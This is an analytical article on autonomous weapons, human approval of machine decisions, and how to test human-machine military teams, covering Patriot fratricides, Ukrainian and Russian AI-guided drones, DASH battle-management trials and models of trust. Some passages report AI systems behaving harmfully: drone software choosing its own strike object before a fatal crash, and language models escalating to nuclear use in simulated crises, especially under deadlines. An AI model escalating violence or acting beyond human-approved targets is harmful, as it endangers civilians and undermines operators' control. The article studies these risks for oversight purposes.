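During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot uses radar and software to track and classify aircraft and missiles, and it can fire automatically or after an operator approves.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. In findings published in 2004, a UK Ministry of Defence board of inquiry said the Tornado's descent towards the battery fitted the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

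The battery queried the Tornado's identification transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder had lost power. The battery couldn't use a second, unencrypted identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and knew little about what else was flying. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. The board believed that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

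A human did approve this shot. But almost all the crew's information about the aircraft came from the machine, so their approval could add very little. A working data link might have helped more than another person at the console.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer told the battery to make its launchers ready but did not mean this as an order to fire. He says the system was in automatic mode and had already classified the track as a missile, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this is right, the people involved thought the system still needed their approval to fire when they had already given up their last chance to stop it.

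In a third incident, which happened between the other two, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after finding that it had locked on to his aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system had done well against ballistic missiles, but criticised its identification equipment, the poor exchange of data between units and its largely automatic operation. Operators had learned to trust the software. The board recommended involving operators more and changing the displays and training to make this possible.

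The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 missions past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare fault was therefore likely to cause an accident eventually. Because the prior probability that an aircraft was hostile was tiny, the crews needed much stronger evidence before firing than they would have against an active enemy air force.

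### How the US Navy handles Aegis

Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes* and many other US warships, can also fire automatically. Scharre describes how a ship's crew prepares it with "doctrine statements", rules that determine how the system responds to a track based on details such as its speed, height, direction and identification. One statement may leave every step to the crew, while another lets the system fire at fast, low objects coming straight at the ship. Crews write the statements for a particular mission and test them before use. The captain approves them, and a physical switch can block all launches.

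In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, argues that its crews needed deeper training than drills that taught fixed responses. The Aegis procedure requires some of that deeper knowledge, because a crew writing a rule almost always has to think about which friendly aircraft it might match.

But the comparison is imperfect because a warship has a larger crew and more sensors than a Patriot battery, and it can often keep friendly aircraft out of the area around it. Aegis ships have also shot down the wrong aircraft under human control. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The captain had ordered the shots, so careful rules for automatic fire would not have prevented the mistake. The Navy's investigation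 criticised the ship's crew for their poor grasp of the situation and their failure to challenge the captain.

### What happens when automation fails

Experiments help to explain why a crew that relies on automation can struggle when the automation fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. The degree of automation was higher when the machine did more of the work or took over later stages of it, which ran from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to perform worse and knew less about what was going on.

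The disadvantages were clearest when the machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. The software on the hospital's gun would do this if it recommended shooting an object instead of only marking it as a possible drone. Software that only gives advice can therefore still choose the action if its advice is an instruction rather than a description.

In an earlier study, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 people to match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Wrong automated advice reduced accuracy more when the software recommended a decision than when it only organised information. This difference appeared when the software was right 80 percent of the time, but not when it was right 60 percent of the time. The participants may have checked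 the less reliable software more carefully.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a study of licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator, which did not find the expected trade-off between routine performance and performance in difficult conditions. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test what happens when automation fails. The dispute matters for military use because trained crews may resemble the nuclear operators more than they resemble the volunteers in most laboratory experiments. But even an experienced crew may have little practice in taking over from a system that almost never fails, so the nuclear study is not enough to rule out the trade-off.

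### Autonomy in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. One answer is terminal autonomy, which soldiers call "last-mile autonomy". An operator finds and marks a target, and software on the drone follows it for the last seconds of the attack, even if the radio link breaks. Hindustan Times reports that both sides now use this routinely.

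Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It didn't give the number of strikes, and nobody outside the ministry appears to have confirmed the increase. In the ministry's tests that month, a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module from $150 and claims it raises hit rates two to five times.

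The ministry says a human decides when to use the technology. That makes it action after approval, but the scene can change after the human approves. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link to that drone has failed and another drone's camera shows the operator a civilian next to the vehicle, she can't call off the attack.

A Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently went further in leaving the choice of target to software. Operators sent a small drone towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, but its software selected the object to strike, most likely propane tanks. The drone exploded beside a nearby apartment building and killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called these the first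 documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

These accounts all rely on a *New York Times* investigation, which relied largely on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who examined wreckage. The physical evidence is fairly strong. The drones had no antennas for remote control, and readable data on a recovered computer showed which objects the software could attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was an Nvidia product. However, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that investigators found such computers in the wreckage of other drones, while Hindustan Times implies that one came from the drone that killed the three people. Investigators may therefore have inferred some of that drone's behaviour from similar aircraft.

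"Fully autonomous" can also mislead readers about who chose what. The software chose an object within a petrol station that people had already selected. According to The Insider, the drone then failed to steer around a building, so people died because of a failure in flight, not because the software mistook them for propane tanks. Limiting the type of object it could target did not protect them. Human approval of the tanks as a target would not have prevented the collision either, although a working link might have let an operator turn the drone away.

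### The rules in force

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the current version of which is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't say what level is appropriate. Weapons must also keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if they can't, stop or get further input from an operator.

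Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Breaking Defense points out that the 2023 version of the policy exempts some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. The Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to speed up deployment by clarifying the review process. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

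On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires systems that people can monitor and correct. No revised directive was publicly known by late November, though the Pentagon may have issued one without making it public. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter that a hasty revision could weaken the existing limits on area and the ability to stop an attack. He also feared that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into hitting American or allied forces.

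The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes current practice as a human starting each action and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Humans would then veto actions instead of approving them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the official was describing present practice and the passage concerns the future.

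Monitoring is a safeguard only if somebody does it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials can't represent all 300. But a team with no plan for monitoring would struggle to notice if its system made more mistakes in use than it had in tests.

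The UK's equivalent policy is Joint Service Publication 936, which covers AI across defence, including weapons. Its November 2024 version calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army. A related British policy uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither phrase rules out a missile-defence system that fires faster than people can approve each shot. Somebody must still decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon, and an evaluator should ask to see that decision in writing.

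No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them, as they do to every weapon. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Most states favour binding rules, while the United States and Russia are reluctant, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

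### Whether human approval means anything

Critics argue that a person who approves a machine's proposals often controls very little. She may have only seconds to decide, and she may see only the data that produced the proposal. Her superiors may also expect her to explain rejections but not approvals. Crews can train against automation bias, but training doesn't give them missing data. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported an anonymous Israeli intelligence officer's account of spending about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

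The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A formal approval step can therefore make a team less safe if designers and commanders rely on it and leave out other checks.

Defenders of faster systems reply that waiting for a person also gets people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. Nobody can be sure it would have stopped both missiles. But a missile flying at 900 metres per second covers 25 kilometres in 28 seconds, and a crew that spends 20 of those seconds talking may not have time to fire.

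In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo aims to speed up the approval of equipment and leaves the rules for using it unchanged. The same reasoning can apply to a decision to fire, but only where delay is dangerous. It supports automatic fire against a missile about to hit a ship much better than it supports limiting the review of a building to 20 seconds, because the building will still be there the next day.

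For each type of target, a commander can compare the harm a delay would cause with what a reviewer could learn in that time. The *Stark*'s crew needed a response within seconds. The Patriot crew in Kuwait would probably have spared the Tornado by waiting a little longer, but they couldn't have known that. If the object had been a missile, the delay might have killed them.

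## Testing the team before it is used

To decide how long a reviewer should spend on each proposed target, a commander needs to know how often the software is wrong and how often reviewers notice. The developer can measure the software's error rate in a laboratory, but measuring how often reviewers catch the errors requires a test with the people who will use the software.

### Why testing the model alone is not enough

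Developers usually test a model by giving it examples with known answers and counting how many it gets right. This doesn't show whether users will feed it good data, understand its output or have time to check it.

The National Academies committee describes a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Under controlled conditions it was about as accurate as human specialists, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, even though the model was as good at recognising the disease as before. In a 2020 study of the clinics, Beede and colleagues found that poor lighting often spoiled the nurses' photographs, so the software rejected about a fifth of them. Slow internet connections also delayed the results.

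A team can perform worse with a more accurate model. Suppose people leave a model's correct answers alone and fix the mistakes they catch. One model is right 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes are obvious enough that people catch 90 percent of them. The team is then right 98 percent of the time. Another model is right 95 percent of the time, but its mistakes look so plausible that people catch only 20 percent of them. With this model, the team is right 96 percent of the time.

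### The minimum comparison

A test should compare people alone, the machine alone and both together on problems of equal difficulty. It needs the machine's score alone, even if no commander would let the machine work unsupervised, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the people improve its decisions. It should also repeat all three under changed conditions, such as bad weather, missing data or a new enemy tactic.

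Suppose testers give convoy officers and route-planning software 100 problems under normal conditions and 100 after floods have closed roads that the software's map shows as open. The invented results below are the number of good routes out of 100.

| | Officers alone | Software alone | Officers with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| After the floods | 75 | 50 | 60 |

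Under normal conditions, the team does better than either partner alone. After the floods, it still does better than the software alone, but worse than officers without it. A tester who left out the officers' own score would conclude that the team works well in both conditions.

The team's score depends on how people change the software's answers:

team's good routes = software's good routes + errors people catch − errors people introduce

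Under normal conditions, the officers replace 6 of the software's 10 bad routes with good ones and 4 of its 90 good routes with bad ones, which leaves 92 good routes (90 + 6 − 4). After the floods, they correct 14 of 50 bad routes and again replace 4 good ones with bad ones, which leaves 60 good routes (50 + 14 − 4). They correct more bad routes after the floods, but only 28% of them, compared with 60% under normal conditions.

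| What to measure | How to measure it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | experts grade each decision by a standard written in advance, without knowing who or what produced it | letting the developer or the users grade the results |
| Time | from the arrival of the problem to an approved decision | stopping the clock when the software shows its answer |
| Errors caught | count the machine's errors that people correct | counting every change a person makes as a correction |
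| Errors introduced | count the good answers that people spoil, and the people's own good answers that they abandon for the machine's bad ones | failing to record what people would have decided by themselves |
| Recovery | disrupt the exercise partway through, then time how long the team takes to notice and to return to its earlier quality | averaging the disruption into the overall score |

To test how well a team recovers, testers might cut the data link or replace the current map with last year's. The National Academies committee mentions a method that measures the people and the machine before, during and after such a disturbance, but says testers still need better-validated methods. A crew that notices within two minutes that its software has failed may need another forty to recover because nobody has planned a route by hand for months.

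Half the crews should use the software first and half should work without it first, since people improve with practice. The developers shouldn't have seen the test problems, and the crews should have the training and the untidy data they will have in service. Testers can also ask crews how much they trusted the software, but the answers don't replace a count of correct decisions.

### What the US Air Force found in 2025

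The US Air Force has been running a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a military software team write tools for one part of battle management, such as choosing which weapon to use against a target. Air battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft during a fight, then try the tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas.

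The first DASH, in April 2025, dealt with deciding which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that crews worked through a scenario without the new tools, then similar ones with them. With the tools, average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software generated three times as many valid solutions as people did and made about as many errors.

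Every crew started without the tools, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference in speed, but it could explain a smaller difference in quality. The comparison would have been stronger if half the crews had started with the tools.

The second round, in July 2025, concerned the choice of weapon. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, and people would still have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of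 a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can block its sensor. Claude partly blamed the schedule, which gave the developers only two weeks to write the software.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) was more positive, and put the software's accuracy on a par with people's. Both descriptions can be true if people also made many unworkable plans. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and the department said a single change to the tool's algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. Nobody appears to have published a test of the corrected tool.

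The reported gain in speed depends on what one counts. Eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes, and Breaking Defense calculated a figure of about 400 by dividing the time by the number of plans. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*) that the machines made recommendations sixteen times as fast. The accounts don't explain the difference. The useful figure for a commander is how long the crew took to reach a decision it was willing to carry out.

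Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those 300 are valid, 90 are not, and a person who spends ten seconds on each solution needs 50 minutes to check all 300. The tools ranked their solutions, so a battle manager could look at only the first few. That saves time if the ranking is good, but a tool that does not account for cloud when it chooses a weapon may make the same error when it ranks the solutions.

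### DASH 3 and its missing result

The best-known result comes from the third round, in September 2025, which included people from the US, Canada and the UK. Six company teams and one military team built software to generate whole courses of action. An official article on DVIDS, the US military's news and image service, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met that standard.

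Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force judged the options itself. The published accounts leave out the number of options, the grading rules, the other tools' scores, the companies' names and whether the graders knew which options came from software.

The number of options matters because 97 percent was the score of the best of several tools. If seven tools each had a true reliability of 90 percent and produced 30 options, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one would score 97 percent or better by luck alone. Such luck couldn't explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but the best tool might well score lower in a second test.

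Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons to be cautious about comparing the software with people. The organisers had deliberately taken the human crews outside their normal training, and one member was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The scenarios included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and the crews had an hour for a set of problems. They worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of it.

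The software had more help with the briefing, because the best tool's developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat this work each time the data changed. A fair test would count the time this work takes, or at least use data that nobody had prepared for the tool.

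The result still has some value, because real crews also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that stores every missile's range could help them. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her description suggests that crews might use such software to draft a plan, which they would then improve.

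The published DASH 3 results don't include a score for people and software working together. People could have repaired the 3 percent of the best tool's options that were flawed, or spoiled some of the other 97 percent. They could also have spent so long checking the options that little of the tool's speed advantage remained. Without that score, DASH 3 is evidence that one tool outperformed unpractised people at drafting plans, but the tool's value to a team is still unknown.

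Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that a unit can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97 percent of the time, its errors were independent, and nobody caught them, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors after all 13 steps.

### The experiments of 2026

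In May 2026 the Air Force began testing several steps together in an experiment called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that three tools from different developers worked in sequence. The first identified possible actions, the second matched weapons and other resources to them, and the third generated courses of action. Ohlund said early trends resembled previous successes, but the analysis was still under way.

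One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. The team had also had a week of practice, and he didn't say how many of the tasks were done correctly.

The participants in MASH were both users and evaluators. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that they gave immediate feedback to developers sitting behind them, and that the volume and quality of the plans rose markedly in the second week. Working this closely is sensible during development, since developers can fix in an afternoon what might otherwise take months. But they also adjust the software to the same people and problems used to assess it, so the results are a poor guide to how well it works elsewhere. A separate crew should do the final test with new problems.

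Another DASH followed in the summer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools, and scenarios in which the rules for using force changed partway through. Such a change tests recovery well, since a tool may keep proposing attacks that the new rules forbid. The article gives no performance figures, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the crews or the software adjusted.

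### When people and AI do better together

Researchers in other fields have made the comparison that DASH 3 leaves out. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It tests for augmentation, where the combination does better than people alone, and synergy, where it does better than both people alone and AI alone.

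On average, combinations of people and AI showed augmentation but no synergy. They scored 0.64 standard deviations (the typical spread of the scores) above people alone, but 0.23 below the better partner alone. A developer can therefore truthfully report that AI improved people's performance even when the AI would have done better without them.

The average combines cases with different results, and the difference matters when deciding whom to put in a team. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI usually improved on their performance, but when the AI was better, adding people usually made the result worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to follow the AI and when to trust their own judgement.

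Performance also depended on the type of task. Combinations tended to do worse than the better partner alone at making decisions, but showed some promise at creating content. MIT Sloan (2024) emphasised this creative potential when it announced the study, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks, and the average gain could have been due to chance.

In DASH 3 the best software did better than people, so these findings suggest that human changes might lower its score. But drafting a course of action is partly creative, and combinations of people and software seem to do better on creative tasks. The Air Force could find out whether human changes help or hurt for its own tools by grading what its crews produced with them.

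The experiments are also fairly old for AI research. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few could have used language models like those of 2026. Better AI could produce more useful suggestions, but a person's changes to them could also be more likely to do harm.

Later studies suggest that how people and AI combine their judgements matters a good deal. In the 2026 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who saw an AI system's predictions were no more accurate on average. But Zöller, Berger and colleagues found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) that mixed groups of doctors and language models did better than groups of either alone. The researchers used more than 2,000 written cases and combined the diagnoses by a formula, so no doctor saw a model's answer first. The mixed groups benefited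 because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes.

A headquarters could copy this method for judgements that a formula can combine, such as whether a building is still in military use. The human and the machine would have to answer separately, which takes time. The method is less suitable for a whole battle plan, since averaging two good plans may produce one that doesn't work.

### War games without a right answer

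Responses to an international crisis are harder to grade than whether a weapon suits the weather, so researchers have compared what language models and human experts choose to do. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts work in teams to play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked OpenAI's language models of the time to simulate the teams' decisions.

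The models' decisions were broadly similar to the experts' but differed in particular actions and could be more aggressive. The decisions also depended on the model and on whether the researchers asked for a decision directly or had the model simulate a discussion first. The simulated discussions were shallow and implausibly harmonious. The models' decisions didn't change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

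This last result is a reason not to replace people with simulated ones in a test. Real crews include cautious and reckless members who argue with each other, and testers need to see how the software's advice affects their arguments.

More recent work has mostly tested newer models without human players. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on several hundred expert-written crisis scenarios. Some models recommended much more escalation than others, and recommendations also varied with the country being advised. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply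 when it faced a deadline.

Payne's games don't show what a government advised by these models would do, because no real lives were at stake and no human advisers could object. The effect of the deadline is more useful to a tester, because it shows that a model that behaves well without a time limit can behave differently under one. None of these studies measured how experts decide after reading a model's advice, which a test of a human-machine team would need to measure.

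### How little a perfect score can prove

Suppose a team completes 100 test cases without a dangerous error. Its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent. If p is the chance of failure in each case, the chance of 100 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3 percent

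A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate the test can't rule out | Failures this could mean in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 |

In Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions past Patriot batteries. To show with the same confidence that a battery would wrongly fire on fewer than one in 41,000 such missions, testers would need about 123,000 cases without a failure. No army could stage that many with real crews. Testers can run the software through many more simulated cases and save the crews for the hardest ones, but then they have to show that the simulation resembles real conditions.

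The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the team will meet in service. One hundred repetitions of ten scenarios provide much less evidence than 100 different scenarios. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded.

The same reasoning applies to Ohlund's statement that his team saw no hallucinations, or invented facts, in DASH 3. The true rate could be nearly 10 percent if graders checked 30 outputs, but at most about 0.1 percent if they checked 3,000. The published accounts don't give the number of outputs checked.

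### Accuracy in the snow

An average score can also hide a condition in which the software hardly works. Suppose a system recognises vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 40 percent of the time in snow. If a tenth of the test pictures show snow, its overall score is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

A buyer who sees only the accuracy figure of 89.5 percent might use the system in a northern winter. If 60 percent of the pictures there show snow, the system will be right 62 percent of the time, even though the software has not changed.

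A separate score for snow is useful only if it is based on enough pictures. If a tenth of a 200-picture test set showed snow, the system would get about 8 of those 20 pictures right, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. Testers would need roughly 370 snowy pictures to estimate the accuracy to within 5 percentage points, so they have to collect difficult cases on purpose.

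Real systems have shown differences of this size. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. The report did not include a score for people and Maven working together.

Both the software and its data have changed considerably since the 2024 figures. Accounts of Maven's use against Iran in 2026 concentrate on its speed and the number of targets, and don't include newer accuracy figures for different weather. The 2024 figures therefore can't show how well Maven recognises a tank in snow today, but they give a buyer good reason to ask for current results by weather, terrain and type of target.

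The DASH experiments don't yet fill this gap. DVIDS reports that, because of limits in the simulation, people added weather effects to the 2025 rounds by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This can test whether a crew changes its plan after an announcement, but not whether software notices cloud in its own data, which is the problem Claude described after the second round.

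Once testers know the conditions in which accuracy falls, a commander can limit what the machine may do in them. A vehicle-recognition system might be allowed to propose targets in clear weather but, in snow, only to mark objects for a person to examine. Someone also has to check after deployment whether conditions still match those in the test. To apply the snow limit, the crew needs a reliable way to indicate in the software that it is snowing, and the test should include a day when they forget to do so.

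## How trust forms and how to measure it

Software may recognise vehicles well in clear weather and badly in snow, but a crew's trust in it won't necessarily change with the weather. Some soldiers distrust a system before using it, and others still trust it after it has made several mistakes. To judge whether trust matches performance, an evaluator has to know where the trust came from and what each method of measuring it captures.

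### Three layers of trust

Dreslin and Baweja's *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda* summarises a 2015 review in which Hoff and Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances and task. Learned trust comes from past experience with the system and from its current behaviour. Scielzo and Kocak's *A Multi-Domain Robotic Teammate Framework* (2021) applies these layers to military teams. It links dispositional trust to age, personality and culture, and situational trust to task difficulty and the operator's expertise and spare attention.

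The convoy officer, for example, may be wary of software in general. She may trust the route planner less near enemy guns than on a training ground, and more after a month of good routes. If she rates her trust at 3 out of 5, the number alone doesn't show which layer accounts for it. A month of practice might change her learned trust in the planner, but probably not her general wariness.

### A model of learned trust

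Learned trust is the easiest layer to put into numbers, because it changes as the machine succeeds or fails. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model it with a Beta distribution, a range of possible values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. The number a stands for good experiences and b for bad ones. The expected level of trust is:

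trust = a / (a + b)

Suppose a soldier starts with a = 4 and b = 2 because of her disposition and what she has heard about a scouting drone. Her trust in the drone, a/(a + b), is then 4/6, or 67 percent. Each success adds 1 to a, so six successes raise her trust to 10/12, or 83 percent. Each failure adds 3 to b, so one failure then returns it to 10/15, or 67 percent.

Since a + b grows with experience, the same failure does less damage later on:

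| Experience before the failure | Trust before | Trust after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67% | 44% | 22 points |
| 6 successes | 83% | 67% | 17 points |
| 60 successes | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

If the drone always succeeds in the same share r of its tasks, trust eventually settles. With a weight of s for each success and f for each failure, it settles at:

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With the weights of 1 and 3, a drone that succeeds 90 percent of the time would end up with 75 percent trust, compared with 90 percent if successes and failures counted equally. A trust rating of 75 percent is not a prediction that the drone will succeed three times out of four, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the soldier trusts the drone too little. Finding out whether her trust is calibrated requires looking at when she relies on the drone and when she doesn't.

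Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Four drones alerted them to threats with 70, 80 or 90 percent reliability. For most participants, the model fitted best when it gave failures more weight than successes. Its predictions typically differed from people's own ratings by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 points for two older models. This accuracy required a rating after each of the first ten trials and after every tenth trial after that. When people gave ratings only every 25 trials, the typical error rose to 8.5 points.

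The 3 to 1 ratio in the example is only an illustration. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) estimated weights of 4.54 for failure and 3.79 for success in experiments with a robot that moved tiles, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. With those weights, trust in a machine that succeeds 90 percent of the time would settle at 88 percent.

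Some of the asymmetry is also arithmetic. At 67 percent trust, with a weight of 1 for both kinds of event, a success raises the soldier's trust by 5 points and a failure lowers it by 10, because trust has further to fall than to rise. Larger drops than gains therefore don't by themselves show that people weigh failures more heavily. The fitted weights are better evidence because they account for this effect.

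Dreslin and Baweja review experiments from 2015 with more than 2,000 participants. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to follow a human forecaster whose errors were larger. This suggests that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other, which is related to the asymmetry in the model but not the same.

The model fits some people badly. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout, however well the drones did. Guo and Yang call these participants "disbelievers". They use "oscillators" for others whose trust swung up and down too much for the model to fit. A commander who used the model to estimate a crew's trust would need to know which members it fits.

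It also assumes that the machine's ability stays constant and that the person learns at once whether it succeeded. But a software update changes that ability, and in war the person often doesn't learn the outcome right away. The model also gives every failure the same weight, although Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2004 finding that false alarms reduce overall trust more than missed threats do. People can also lose confidence before a task is over. The model in the tile experiments accounts for this by updating its estimate during the task, lowering it if, say, the robot approaches an obstacle too fast.

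### How trust spreads

Soldiers also hear about a machine from each other. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the Beta model to cover reputation. When a colleague reports how far he trusts a drone, the listener compares his figure with her own. If his is higher, *a* increases, and if it is lower, *b* increases. The size of the change is the difference between the two figures, multiplied by her trust in the colleague and by a weight for how strongly she responds to such reports.

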